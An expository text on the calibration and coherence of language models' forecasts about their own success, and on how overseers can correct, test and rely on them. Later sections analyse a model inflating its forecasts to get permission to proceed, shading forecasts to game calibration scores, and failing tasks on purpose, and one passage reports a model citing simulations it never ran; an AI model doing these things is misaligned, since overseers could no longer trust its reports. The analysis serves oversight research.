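A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model may receive feedback during a session, such as a failed test, but it ordinarily receives none on whether the advice it gave yesterday's user was good. A later section covers experiments that supply feedback within a session. Training on the outcomes of past forecasts could improve later ones, though the model would still get no such feedback between updates. Some products carry notes from one session to the next, but these help with calibration only if somebody adds the outcomes.

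So a model that answers 100 users in 100 separate sessions is much more like the forecaster who must commit to forecasts for all 100 coin flips in advance than like Dawid's weather forecaster. If it is unsure how good it is at the users' kind of task, it should expect its errors to tend in the same direction across the sessions.

### Do their probabilities obey the laws?

Unlike the coin forecaster, language models often make incoherent forecasts, and the violations can be very large when the forecasts concern their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with four options, only one of them correct. They presented each option in turn as the model's own answer and asked how confident the model was in it. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but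 their sum averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they presented the same options as a user's answers, the totals were lower but still too high, at about 135% to 243%.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found similar excesses with a small Qwen reasoning model. They also compared the model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step once it had the answer to the first. Anyone who can answer the whole question can answer the second step, so confidence shouldn't fall. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, it fell on 31% of the questions. The model's stated confidence fell on only 4.9%, but mainly because it was nearly always close to certainty. The 31% may partly reflect the measure, since agreement between samples is not quite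 the same as a stated belief.

Models built to produce probabilities do better, but they are still not coherent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 480 statements, each paired with its negation. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. The language model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-token probabilities. Under the next-token method, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

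The coherence of a model's forecasts depends heavily on whether it sees related questions together. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had 15 models forecast a stock's next-day return for 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, each in a separate session, to imitate questions from users who share no context. Then they computed the largest profit that someone betting against the model's probabilities could guarantee. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either. Buying a bet on each range and selling one on their union earns 0.0334 whatever the return.

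This profit, per unit staked, equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that has to move furthest. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a mention that the user felt optimistic, could make it about ten times as large for GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers asked that model all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared.

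Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast in forecasts of political, economic and social events. They checked whether three models gave equal probabilities to equivalent descriptions, gave exhaustive alternatives probabilities that add up to 1, and never gave an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. In almost every comparison across separate conversations, the models broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that persists between conversations.

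Dawid's theorem applies only when all of the forecasts come from a single prior. A model's forecasts across sessions don't meet this condition, so coherence doesn't force the model to claim that it is calibrated.

A coherent forecaster also has to update correctly. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of proteins, gave models the exact probabilities of every measurement, and compared their updated beliefs with the correct ones. The models were far off after a few measurements when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning brought them close to exact on problems with a formula for the answer. On harder problems that require simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed to simulate, but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

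A model that thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50% also needs the law of total probability to arrive at 70%. Under this law, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on this law in *Latent Coherence*. In one item, newspapers with different track records report on whether a factory will close. The correct answers are a 25.8% chance that one of the papers is careful, and a chance of closure of 11.4% if it is and 37.4% if it isn't, which gives a weighted average of 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these four numbers in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance of closure with the weighted average calculated from its other three answers.

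The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current models come close to satisfying this law even across separate calls, at least when the evidence is in the prompt. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. In some models the gaps persisted when Potash reworded the questions, and they mostly differed from item to item, so neither asking repeatedly nor applying a fixed correction would remove them.

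An overseer can measure such gaps before any outcome is known. In every model, answers with large gaps were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with small ones, partly because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the correct one. Which of the two was closer depended on the model, so a large gap is a reason to review an answer, but not to replace it with the average of its parts.

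## How an overseer can learn from a miscalibrated forecaster

An overseer can use a model's forecasts without believing them, just as someone who knows their bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can still work out their weight. If the overseer knows how often tasks succeed when the model forecasts a 90% chance of success, they can use that rate to make their own estimate and base their decision on it.

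Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, built a theory of expert advice on this idea. The decision maker first expresses what they know about the expert as probabilities, then updates on the expert's opinion as on any other evidence. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, extended the approach to forecasters whose probabilities may be incoherent. If it rains on only half the days when a meteorologist forecasts a 2/3 chance of rain, they write, "his 2/3 actually means 1/2", but the forecasts may still be informative.

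In symbols, with $S$ for success, $F$ for failure and $q$ for the stated probability, the update by likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(S \mid q)}{P(F \mid q)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(q \mid S)}{P(q \mid F)}.$$

All of these probabilities are the overseer's, and the formula treats $q$ only as an output of the model. It would still work if the model output "blue" instead of 0.9, provided the overseer knew how often the model outputs "blue" before successes and before failures.

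For the model with the 100-task record, the formula gives corrected forecasts of 80% and 30%. Suppose a good release earns 1 point and a bad one loses 3, so the overseer should release work only when its chance of being good is above 75%. Without forecasts, the overseer would send everything to review, but with them it can release the 60 tasks forecast at 0.9. At the corrected rate of 80%, 48 of those are good and 12 are bad, for a score of 48 − 36 = 12 points.

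An overseer who used the uncorrected forecasts would make the same decisions here, because 0.9 is above the threshold and 0.7 is below it. The correction changes a decision only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the corrected one. If a bad release loses 7 points, for example, the threshold is 87.5%. Releasing the 60 tasks forecast at 0.9 then loses 36 points in total, whereas an overseer who corrects that forecast to 80% sends them all to review.

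Corrections can also make a forecast more extreme. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, the investigator starts at 50% and expects the forecaster's log-odds, the logarithm of $q/(1-q)$, to scatter around +1 if the event is going to happen and around −1 if it isn't, with a variance of 1.25. By Bayes' theorem, the investigator should multiply the stated log-odds by 2/1.25 = 1.6, so a stated 67% becomes 75% and a stated 82% becomes 92%. With a variance of 2, the investigator should adopt the forecasts unchanged, and with a larger variance should move them toward 50%.

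Lindley and colleagues thought the main practical obstacle was working out what forecasts a forecaster gives before events that happen and before events that don't. This is easier with an AI model than with a human expert, since an overseer can run the model on thousands of tasks with known outcomes and count how often it gives each forecast in either case.

### What the overseer already knows

The overseer often has other information about a task, and the forecast may repeat it. For example, if the 60 tasks forecast at 0.9 were exactly the short ones, an overseer who sees that a new task is short already gives it an 80% chance, and a forecast of 0.9 doesn't change that.

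Morris later showed in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) that, under his assumptions, a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own and rescale the results to add up to 1. For the short task, with 80% from the overseer and a corrected 80% from the model, this shortcut gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, which is too high. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that Morris's multiplicative rule does not allow for dependence between the two opinions. To account for dependence, the decision maker has to assess how the expert's statements relate to the outcome given what the decision maker already believes, which the rule was meant to avoid. In the example, the overseer has to compute the likelihood ratio among short tasks alone, where it is 1, so the overseer's estimate should stay at 80%.

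So the same forecasts are informative to an overseer who hasn't seen the tasks and useless to one who has. For this sort of reason, *Calibration and the Expert Problem* suggests that calibration and refinement can't usefully be defined without reference to a particular decision maker.

*A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) defines an expert as someone whose forecast you would adopt unchanged. You would do so if you thought the expert had all your relevant information and processed it as you would with the right training. DeGroot notes that you can make sure the expert has your information by telling them everything you know. An overseer can put notes about the task in the model's prompt, but a track record the model built without such notes may then no longer apply.

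### Why corrected forecasts lead to better decisions

Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, studied how to compare forecasters by the decisions that their forecasts support. He proved that recalibrating a forecaster, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed for it, leads to decisions at least as good as those based on the original forecasts. This is because someone who sees only the forecasts has to treat all tasks with the same forecast alike. The total value of releasing such a group depends only on how many of its tasks succeeded, so the observed frequency is enough to identify the better choice for the group.

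Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), had two reservations about corrections of this kind. One is that the observed frequencies arrive after the decisions they would have improved. The other is that using them for later decisions requires assuming that the new cases resemble the old ones. The theorem compares the two forecasters on a completed record, so it does not support that assumption.

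### Correcting forecasts as they arrive

Foster and Hart's method, calibeating, lets the overseer correct forecasts as they arrive instead of in retrospect. Whenever the model forecasts a 0.9 chance of success, the overseer replaces that number with the success rate on earlier tasks that received the same forecast. The first time, the overseer can use 0.9 itself. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run the replacements have a Brier score no higher than the model's refinement, which is the score that correction in retrospect would achieve. The overseer therefore corrects the miscalibration while keeping the benefit of how the model sorts tasks. The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

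The cost of not knowing the frequencies in advance is small. For a group of $n$ tasks with the same forecast, let $a_s$ be the outcome of the $s$-th task and $\bar a_s$ the success rate over the first $s$. Then

$$\sum_{s=1}^{n}(a_s-\bar a_{s-1})^2-\sum_{s=1}^{n}(a_s-\bar a_n)^2=\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{(a_s-\bar a_{s-1})^2}{s}\le 1+\ln n,$$

where $\bar a_0$ stands for whatever forecast the overseer uses the first time. The first sum is the total penalty with running averages, and the second is the penalty with the final average.

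With groups of 60 and 40 tasks, the extra penalty is at most 0.098 per task. That is more than the 0.07 the overseer could gain by correcting the model, so after only 100 tasks the guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement. The typical result is better than this worst case. If successes arrive at random, at rates of 80% and 30%, the expected Brier score is about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the raw forecasts and 0.18 for forecasts corrected in retrospect. After 10,000 tasks in the same proportions, even the worst case adds only 0.002 per task. Each group adds its own penalty, so if a model uses a hundred different probabilities, the overseer may do better to round them to a few values first.

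An overseer with two forecasters can apply the same method to each combination of forecasts. DeGroot gives an example in which two calibrated experts each say either 1/4 or 3/4. Both say 1/4 in 1 case out of 16, both say 3/4 in 9, and they disagree in the other 6. The event happens whenever they agree and never when they disagree, so when both give it a 25% chance, it is certain to happen. No weighted average of the two forecasts could reveal this, but a separate record for each combination soon would. The drawback is the number of groups, which can reach 100 for two models that use ten probabilities each.

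### Beyond the Brier score

A lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions for every overseer. Suppose a second model attempts 100 tasks, forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on 40 and a 0.4 chance on the other 60, and succeeds at those rates. It has the same Brier score as the corrected version of the first model, but which one is more useful depends on how cautious the overseer is.

| | First model, corrected | Second model |
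|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.8 on 60 tasks, 0.3 on 40 | 0.9 on 40 tasks, 0.4 on 60 |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Points if a bad release costs 3 (release above 75%) | 12 | 24 |
| Points if a bad release costs 0.5 (release above 33%) | 42 | 40 |

According to DeGroot, one calibrated expert is better than another for every decision if you can imitate the second expert's forecasts by adding noise to the first's. You can't imitate either model's forecasts by adding noise to the other's.

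Foster and Hart (2026) show that calibration carries over from the Brier score to every proper scoring rule whose penalties have a finite limit, but calibeating may not. In their counterexample, two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one matches the other's refinement under the Brier score but falls short under a different rule.

The running averages keep their guarantee under any proper score whose penalty changes only slightly when the forecast does. A release threshold doesn't meet this condition, because the overseer's score can jump when the forecast crosses the threshold. Suppose a good release earns 1 point and a bad one loses 1, so the overseer releases work only when the forecast is above 50%, and successes and failures strictly alternate, starting with a success. The running average is above 50% before each failure and exactly 50% before each success after the first. From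 the second task on, the overseer therefore releases every failure and sends every success to review.

Foster and Hart's solution is a partly random procedure that keeps a separate record for each combination of the model's forecast and the procedure's corrected forecast. The guarantee then holds for all bounded proper scores at once, and so for any threshold. The alternating sequence is contrived, and an overseer whose running averages stay well away from the threshold has little need for the more complicated procedure.

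### What a record can support

The corrected forecast of 80% is an estimate from 60 tasks. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 68% to 88%, which includes the 75% threshold. If the overseer started out considering every rate equally likely, the probability that the next such task succeeds is 49/62, or 79%, so releasing it is still the better choice. But there is about a one in five chance that the rate is below 75%, in which case releasing such tasks will lose points over time.

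Records are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at 299 trials. So about 300 failure-free trials are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the model fails once during the trials, the numbers of trials needed rise to about 470 and 47,000.

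The same arithmetic applies to a model's most confident forecasts. To support a 99.9% forecast of success at the same confidence level, an overseer needs about 3,000 tasks with that forecast and no failures. If the model gives a 99.9% forecast on one task in ten, it has to attempt about 30,000 tasks to produce that many.

Checking whether a model can predict its own rare failures is harder still. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 tasks and warns before 90% of its failures and 1% of its successes. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 90, far higher than in any of the earlier examples. Even so, a warning raises the probability of failure only to 0.9%, so more than 99% of warnings are false alarms. The overseer would need about 200,000 tasks to observe just 20 failures and check the 90% figure against them.

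These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. If 300 tasks come from 30 software projects, and all ten tasks in a project succeed or fail together, the overseer effectively has 30 trials. If none of them fail, the overseer can only conclude that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The overseer's own decisions can also leave gaps in the record. The overseer may never record a reliable outcome for work released without a check, so the record stops growing for the forecasts that lead to release. Checking a random sample of released tasks solves this, but slowly. If the overseer checks 5% of them, collecting 300 outcomes takes about 6,000 releases.

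### When the tasks or the model change

Seidenfeld's other reservation, that new cases may not resemble the old ones, applies to any correction. Suppose the overseer receives a new batch of tasks and knows from similar batches that the model will succeed on only 40% of them, down from 60%. If the model forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on a task, the right correction depends on what has stayed the same since the earlier tasks.

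The batch may contain fewer of the easier tasks, in which case 80% of the tasks forecast at 0.9 still succeed. Alternatively, failures may have become more common while the model still forecasts 0.9 for 80% of the tasks that succeed and 30% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is then unchanged, but applying it to a starting success probability of 40% gives 64%. With a threshold of 75%, the overseer should release the task in the first case and review it in the second.

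The overseer can tell these cases apart before any outcomes are known by counting how often the model forecasts 0.9. The share should be 20% of the batch in the first case and 50% in the second. Any other share means that neither assumption holds, which is quite possible when the model starts work in a new field. The overseer then has to check some of the new tasks before relying on any correction.

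Changes to the model raise the same problem. Lindley and colleagues assumed that the forecaster's information stays fixed and left changes in it for later work. A developer can change a model's information without changing its weights, by giving it web access or a new prompt. Updating the weights can change both how often the model succeeds and what it forecasts.

Running averages respond slowly to changes in a model's reliability. Suppose a model has succeeded on 90% of the 1,000 tasks for which it gave a particular forecast, and after an update succeeds on only 50% of such tasks. After 100 more of them, the running average is still 86%. Foster and Hart's guarantee still holds, because it compares the running averages with the best single correction for the whole period, and no single correction suits both versions of the model.

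An overseer can start a new record after each update, or keep a fixed set of tasks and run every new version on it. A few hundred tasks are enough to correct common forecasts again, unless the tasks are in the new version's training data. But bounds on rare failures are much harder to restore. If the developer updates the model every two months and the overseer checks 5,000 tasks a month, each version's record ends at 10,000 tasks. Even with no failures, that only shows a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300.

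## Passing a calibration test without knowledge, or with a stake in the answer

A forecaster can have a good calibration record without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes, even if it doesn't know how the outcomes arise. Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the paper took seven years to get published, after many rejections on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

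Foster and Vohra's theorem is compatible with Oakes's proof that any given prior is miscalibrated in some world. In Oakes's world, the weather depends on the exact number the forecaster is about to state. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the adversary in Foster and Vohra's theorem as seeing everything the forecaster does except its randomization. The adversary can know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but it has to choose today's weather before the forecaster randomly draws today's number.

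### How to be calibrated on any sequence

The simplest case has only two forecasts, 0.25 and 0.75. The forecaster counts as calibrated if it rains on at most half of the days with a forecast of 0.25 and on at least half of the days with a forecast of 0.75. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an explicit method. If either forecast currently meets its condition, the forecaster states that forecast. Otherwise it has rained too often after 0.25 and too rarely after 0.75, and the forecaster picks between the two forecasts at random.

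Suppose the forecaster has given a 0.25 chance of rain on 40 days and a 0.75 chance on another 40. It rained on 24 days in the first group and 18 in the second. The limit for both groups is 20, so the first has 4 rainy days too many and the second has 2 too few. The forecaster now says 0.25 with probability 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3 and 0.75 with probability 2/3.

To see why this works, add up the squared errors: 4² + 2² = 20. Each new day raises the limit for its forecast by half a day, so a rainy day moves the error by half. If it rains, a forecast of 0.25 increases the surplus from 4 to 4.5, while a forecast of 0.75 reduces the shortfall from 2 to 1.5. The expected sum is then

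$$\tfrac13\,(4.5^2 + 2^2) + \tfrac23\,(4^2 + 1.5^2) = 20.25.$$

If it stays dry, the errors move the other way and the expected sum is again 20.25, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing dry weather over rain. On days when the forecaster doesn't randomize, the sum also rises by at most 0.25. After 10,000 days, the expected sum is therefore at most 2,500, so neither error should exceed about 50 days, or 0.5% of the total. The errors grow like the square root of the number of days, so as a share of all days they go to zero.

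The method also works with finer forecasts. It can't rain too rarely on days given the lowest forecast, or too often on days given the highest. So if every forecast's record is wrong, there must be two neighboring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher. The forecaster randomizes between those two, which in Foster's words "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

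Hart's own proof is shorter and less explicit. A forecaster that knew the adversary's strategy could be calibrated by calculating each day's chance of rain and stating it, rounded. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite two-player games implies that if there is a good reply to every strategy of the adversary, a single randomized strategy does equally well against all of them. Hart shows that $N^3$ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most $1/N$, so an ignorant forecaster can achieve an expected error of at most 10 percentage points in 1,000 days.

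These forecasts have some value, since Foster and Hart show that an overseer who acts on calibrated forecasts at face value has no regret in the long run. But they may contain no information about which tasks will succeed.

### From calibration to almost any test

An ignorant forecaster can still pass if the tester also checks the forecasts on chosen subsets of the days, as Dawid's critic does. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that such a forecaster can pass any countable list of these checks at once. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out, though no program could then produce the forecasts. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, go beyond calibration. They treat a statistical test as a gambler who bets against the forecasts and refutes them by becoming infinitely rich.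 A forecaster that knows the gambler's strategy and can randomize can keep the gambler from becoming infinitely rich, whatever the outcomes are.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that ignorant forecasters can pass any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and that reliably passes informed forecasters. If anyone who states the true probabilities passes with 95% probability, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass with 95% probability on every sequence of outcomes. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), explains the result.

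The proof again reverses the order of play. If the adversary chooses a sequence at random, its method of choosing is a probability distribution. A forecaster that knew this distribution could pass by stating its probabilities, because the test passes any forecaster that states the true probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomized forecaster passes without knowing the distribution. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among tests with this property is another test with the same property.

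Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski later extended the result to tests that can reject a forecaster at some finite time but never finally approve one. Shmaya (2008), in *Many Inspections Are Manipulable*, dropped the requirement that rejection happen at a finite time. The result then covers every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, except some that are too irregular to use in practice.

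A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem. An overseer who sees a Brier score of 0.24 can't tell whether the forecaster is ignorant or the events are hard to predict. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass

All of these results depend on assumptions about the test, and several economists have dropped one of those assumptions and found tests that work. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, require the forecaster to give a full probability distribution over infinite sequences at the start. For each distribution, their test specifies a set of sequences that has probability 1 under that distribution but is negligible in the topological sense that Belot used. The forecaster passes if the actual sequence falls in the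 set. A forecaster with the true distribution is certain to pass, but any method of choosing a distribution at random is certain to fail on a non-negligible set of sequences.

Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, which standard set theory can neither prove nor refute, though Olszewski and Sandroni later found such a test without assuming it. Some tests of this type can reject an ignorant forecaster after finitely many outcomes, but the wait can be extremely long and depends on the forecaster.

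A tester with a prior is in a much better position. Colin Stewart showed in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2011) that such a tester can usually tell informed from uninformed forecasters by comparing likelihoods, as long as the uninformed ones don't learn too quickly. The tester only has to consider the sequences of outcomes it thinks are reasonably likely, rather than every possible sequence.

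A simple version of the comparison divides the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes by the probability the tester gave it. If the forecaster knows nothing the tester doesn't, the tester's expected value for this ratio is 1. So under the tester's probabilities, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however the forecaster randomizes.

Testers can also compare several forecasters. The test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) groups the days that share the same combination of forecasts and checks whether each forecaster is calibrated within each group. If one says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the observed frequency can't match both. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities always passes, and an ignorant one tested alongside it fails for all but a topologically negligible set of processes. The guarantee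 is weaker if no forecaster knows the true probabilities. A stricter version of the test stops two ignorant forecasters from both passing, except on a negligible set of sequences, but it also fails some forecasters that know the true probabilities.

Finally, the ignorant forecaster may need an unrealistic amount of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra (2009) describe a quick test on sequences that encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass, a forecaster must give high probability to the correct factors when they come up, so it must be able to factor the number. This is thought to be infeasible for large numbers, even though the test can check the factors just by multiplying them. Foster and Vohra suggest being skeptical when a forecaster that passes a simple test is vastly more complicated than the test, as language models always are.

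### Testing a model on a fixed set of tasks

Most of these theorems assume that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The method with the 0.25 and 0.75 days only looks at past errors and balances them. If an overseer runs a model on 100 tasks in separate sessions and reveals no outcomes, the model can't balance its errors this way. An overseer who wants to test a model's knowledge should withhold the outcomes.

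Even without seeing outcomes, a model that has learned its overall success rate in training can be calibrated by stating that rate every time. Like the earlier constant forecaster, it then has no discrimination, because it gives the same forecast for tasks it gets right and tasks it gets wrong.

The overseer also doesn't have to accept the theorems' worst case, in which any sequence might occur and the tester has no opinion about it. Suppose the overseer gave each of the 100 tasks in the earlier record a 60% chance of success. The model's raw forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 make the outcomes about 30 times less probable than the overseer's forecasts do, so the model fails the likelihood comparison. But the overseer can correct each forecast as it arrives by applying Dawid's formula $(r+1)/(n+2)$ to the earlier tasks with the same forecast. The corrected forecasts make the outcomes about 8,700 times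 more probable than the constant 60% does. Either the model's forecasts contain information about the tasks that the overseer didn't use, or the overseer has seen an event to which it gave a probability of less than 1 in 8,700.

The overseer can also easily compare the model with others by giving them the same tasks. It can also ask a saved copy of the model for forecasts about tasks that never come up. The tests in Shmaya's theorem can't use such forecasts.

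### Shading forecasts to look calibrated

Seidenfeld pointed out in his 1985 paper that calibration scores over a short run aren't proper, so even a forecaster that knows the true probabilities may score better by misstating them.

Two tasks are enough to show this. The first has a 50% chance of success, the second is certain to fail, and the model's honest forecasts are 0.5 and 0. Those forecasts give it an ECE of 0.25 whatever happens, because a single outcome is always 0.5 away from a forecast of 0.5. If it instead forecasts 0.5 for the second task whenever the first one succeeds, half of its 0.5 forecasts come true in those cases, and its ECE is 0. On average, this trick lowers its ECE from 0.25 to 0.125 but worsens its expected Brier score from 0.125 to 0.1875.

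*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example. The first third of the outcomes are fair coin flips, the next third are all 0, and the last third are all 1. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for every flip, but the flips usually don't split evenly, so its ECE shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for just enough of the certain outcomes to even out the split, and ends with an ECE of exactly zero.

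A model can also improve its score by shading its forecasts when it gets no feedback. Suppose it knows that its chances of success on 100 tasks are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, and the overseer computes ECE without binning. If the model reports these 100 different probabilities, each is compared with only one outcome, and the expected ECE is about 0.39. If it says 0.7 for every task, the expected ECE is about 0.04. The model therefore scores better by hiding everything it knows about which tasks are harder. Binning reduces this effect but doesn't generally eliminate it.

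A calibration measure is truthful if honest forecasts get the best expected score. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) examined the existing measures for sequential forecasts and found all of them far from truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) presents an exactly truthful measure for a fixed batch of forecasts. Gokul and colleagues prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no exactly truthful measure can reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. On some rare histories, the honest record looks so bad that the forecaster gains by forecasting dishonestly to improve it. However, they also construct measures for which this gain shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

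An overseer can avoid most of this by using calibration error only for diagnosis. If a developer wants to reward a model for its forecasts, the Brier score gives the model no incentive to distort them, provided the model has nothing else at stake.

### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

A model often has more than its score at stake, because the overseer uses the forecast to decide whether the model may proceed. Suppose a model's best estimate of its chance of success is 0.6, and the overseer lets it proceed only if it forecasts at least 0.8. By the formula for the expected Brier score, forecasting 0.8 instead of 0.6 adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the model's expected penalty. If its objective values being allowed to proceed at more than 0.04, in the same units, misreporting is the better strategy.

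In general, if permission is worth $B$ and the threshold is $t$, the model gains by claiming $t$ whenever its true belief is less than $\sqrt{B}$ below it. Multiplying the penalty by 100 shrinks this range from 0.2 to 0.02 in the example. No multiple removes it, because the expected penalty for exaggerating is proportional to the square of the exaggeration, which is tiny when the exaggeration is small.

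An overseer who knows the size of the stake can allow for it. Suppose the model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and permission is worth 0.04. The model then forecasts exactly 0.8 for everything it believes to be between 0.6 and 0.8, so a fifth of all its forecasts are 0.8, and only 70% of those come true. If the overseer wants to release only work with a real chance of at least 80%, it can demand a forecast of 1.0, which the model will give exactly when its belief is above 0.8. The overseer then makes the right decision on every task, even though the forecasts for the released tasks are overconfident by 10 points on average.

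This fails when the stake varies and the overseer can't see it. A model could forecast honestly on 999 tasks and report 0.8 instead of 0.6 on the one task where it has a lot to gain. That would worsen its average Brier score by 0.00004 in expectation, which is too little to detect in any record. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem with fund managers, who can use derivatives to produce good-looking returns for years while hiding a risk of very large losses. A good record on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence about a forecast in an unusual case where the model would benefit from a particular answer.

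A model can have a stake in its forecasts without having humanlike motives. A deployed model usually gets no score for its forecasts, and any tendency to skew them comes from training. If training rewards finished tasks heavily and accurate forecasts only slightly, it will favor whatever forecasts get the model permission to continue. Training can also lower forecasts, for example if it penalizes the model for failures in released work but not for sending work to review. A later section covers the evidence on whether models' reports about themselves are in fact flattering.

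### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, the model's forecast has not affected its chance of success. But an overseer may respond to a forecast in a way that changes that chance. Suppose a task has a 60% chance of success if the model works alone and 90% if an engineer helps, and the overseer sends an engineer whenever the forecast is below 80%. Any forecast below 80% then makes the true chance 90%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%. As in Oakes's world, no forecast is correct, because the true chance jumps as the forecast crosses the threshold.

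Foster and Vohra's randomization doesn't help here because it works against an adversary that has to act before the forecaster draws its forecast, and the overseer acts after seeing it.

The overseer can fix this by varying its response gradually with the forecast. If the probability of sending an engineer falls linearly from 1 at a forecast of 0.7 to 0 at a forecast of 0.9, then a forecast of 0.78 is correct, because the engineer comes with probability 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. A simpler solution is to ask for two forecasts, one with help and one without. The overseer must then sometimes decide at random whether to send the engineer, because otherwise it may never see an outcome for one of the two.

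There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose the overseer gives a task its full computing budget only if the forecast is at least 0.5, and the chance of success is 80% with the budget and 10% without it. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.1 are then both self-fulfilling. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because the outcome is more predictable without the budget. A model trained only on that score would therefore learn to forecast 0.1, which makes the task likely to fail.

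Self-forecasts have this problem even if the overseer never reacts to them, because the model also does the task it is forecasting. It can forecast a 0% chance of success, fail on purpose, and get a perfect Brier score. If a model has a 60% chance of success, tries its best, and forecasts honestly, its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. Trying is then worthwhile only if the reward for success is more than 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4 in the same units. With a smaller reward, a model could get perfect calibration and an AUROC of 1 by attempting only the tasks it is sure it can do and deliberately failing the rest.

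## Experiments on confidence in single answers

Most experiments on self-forecasts use single questions with known answers, because researchers can ask and grade thousands of them with little effort. Many still use two measures that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, one taken after the model answers and one before.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues worked with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most were pure language models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. In the easiest test, the model saw a multiple-choice question with lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next piece of text. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Both accuracy and calibration dropped when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

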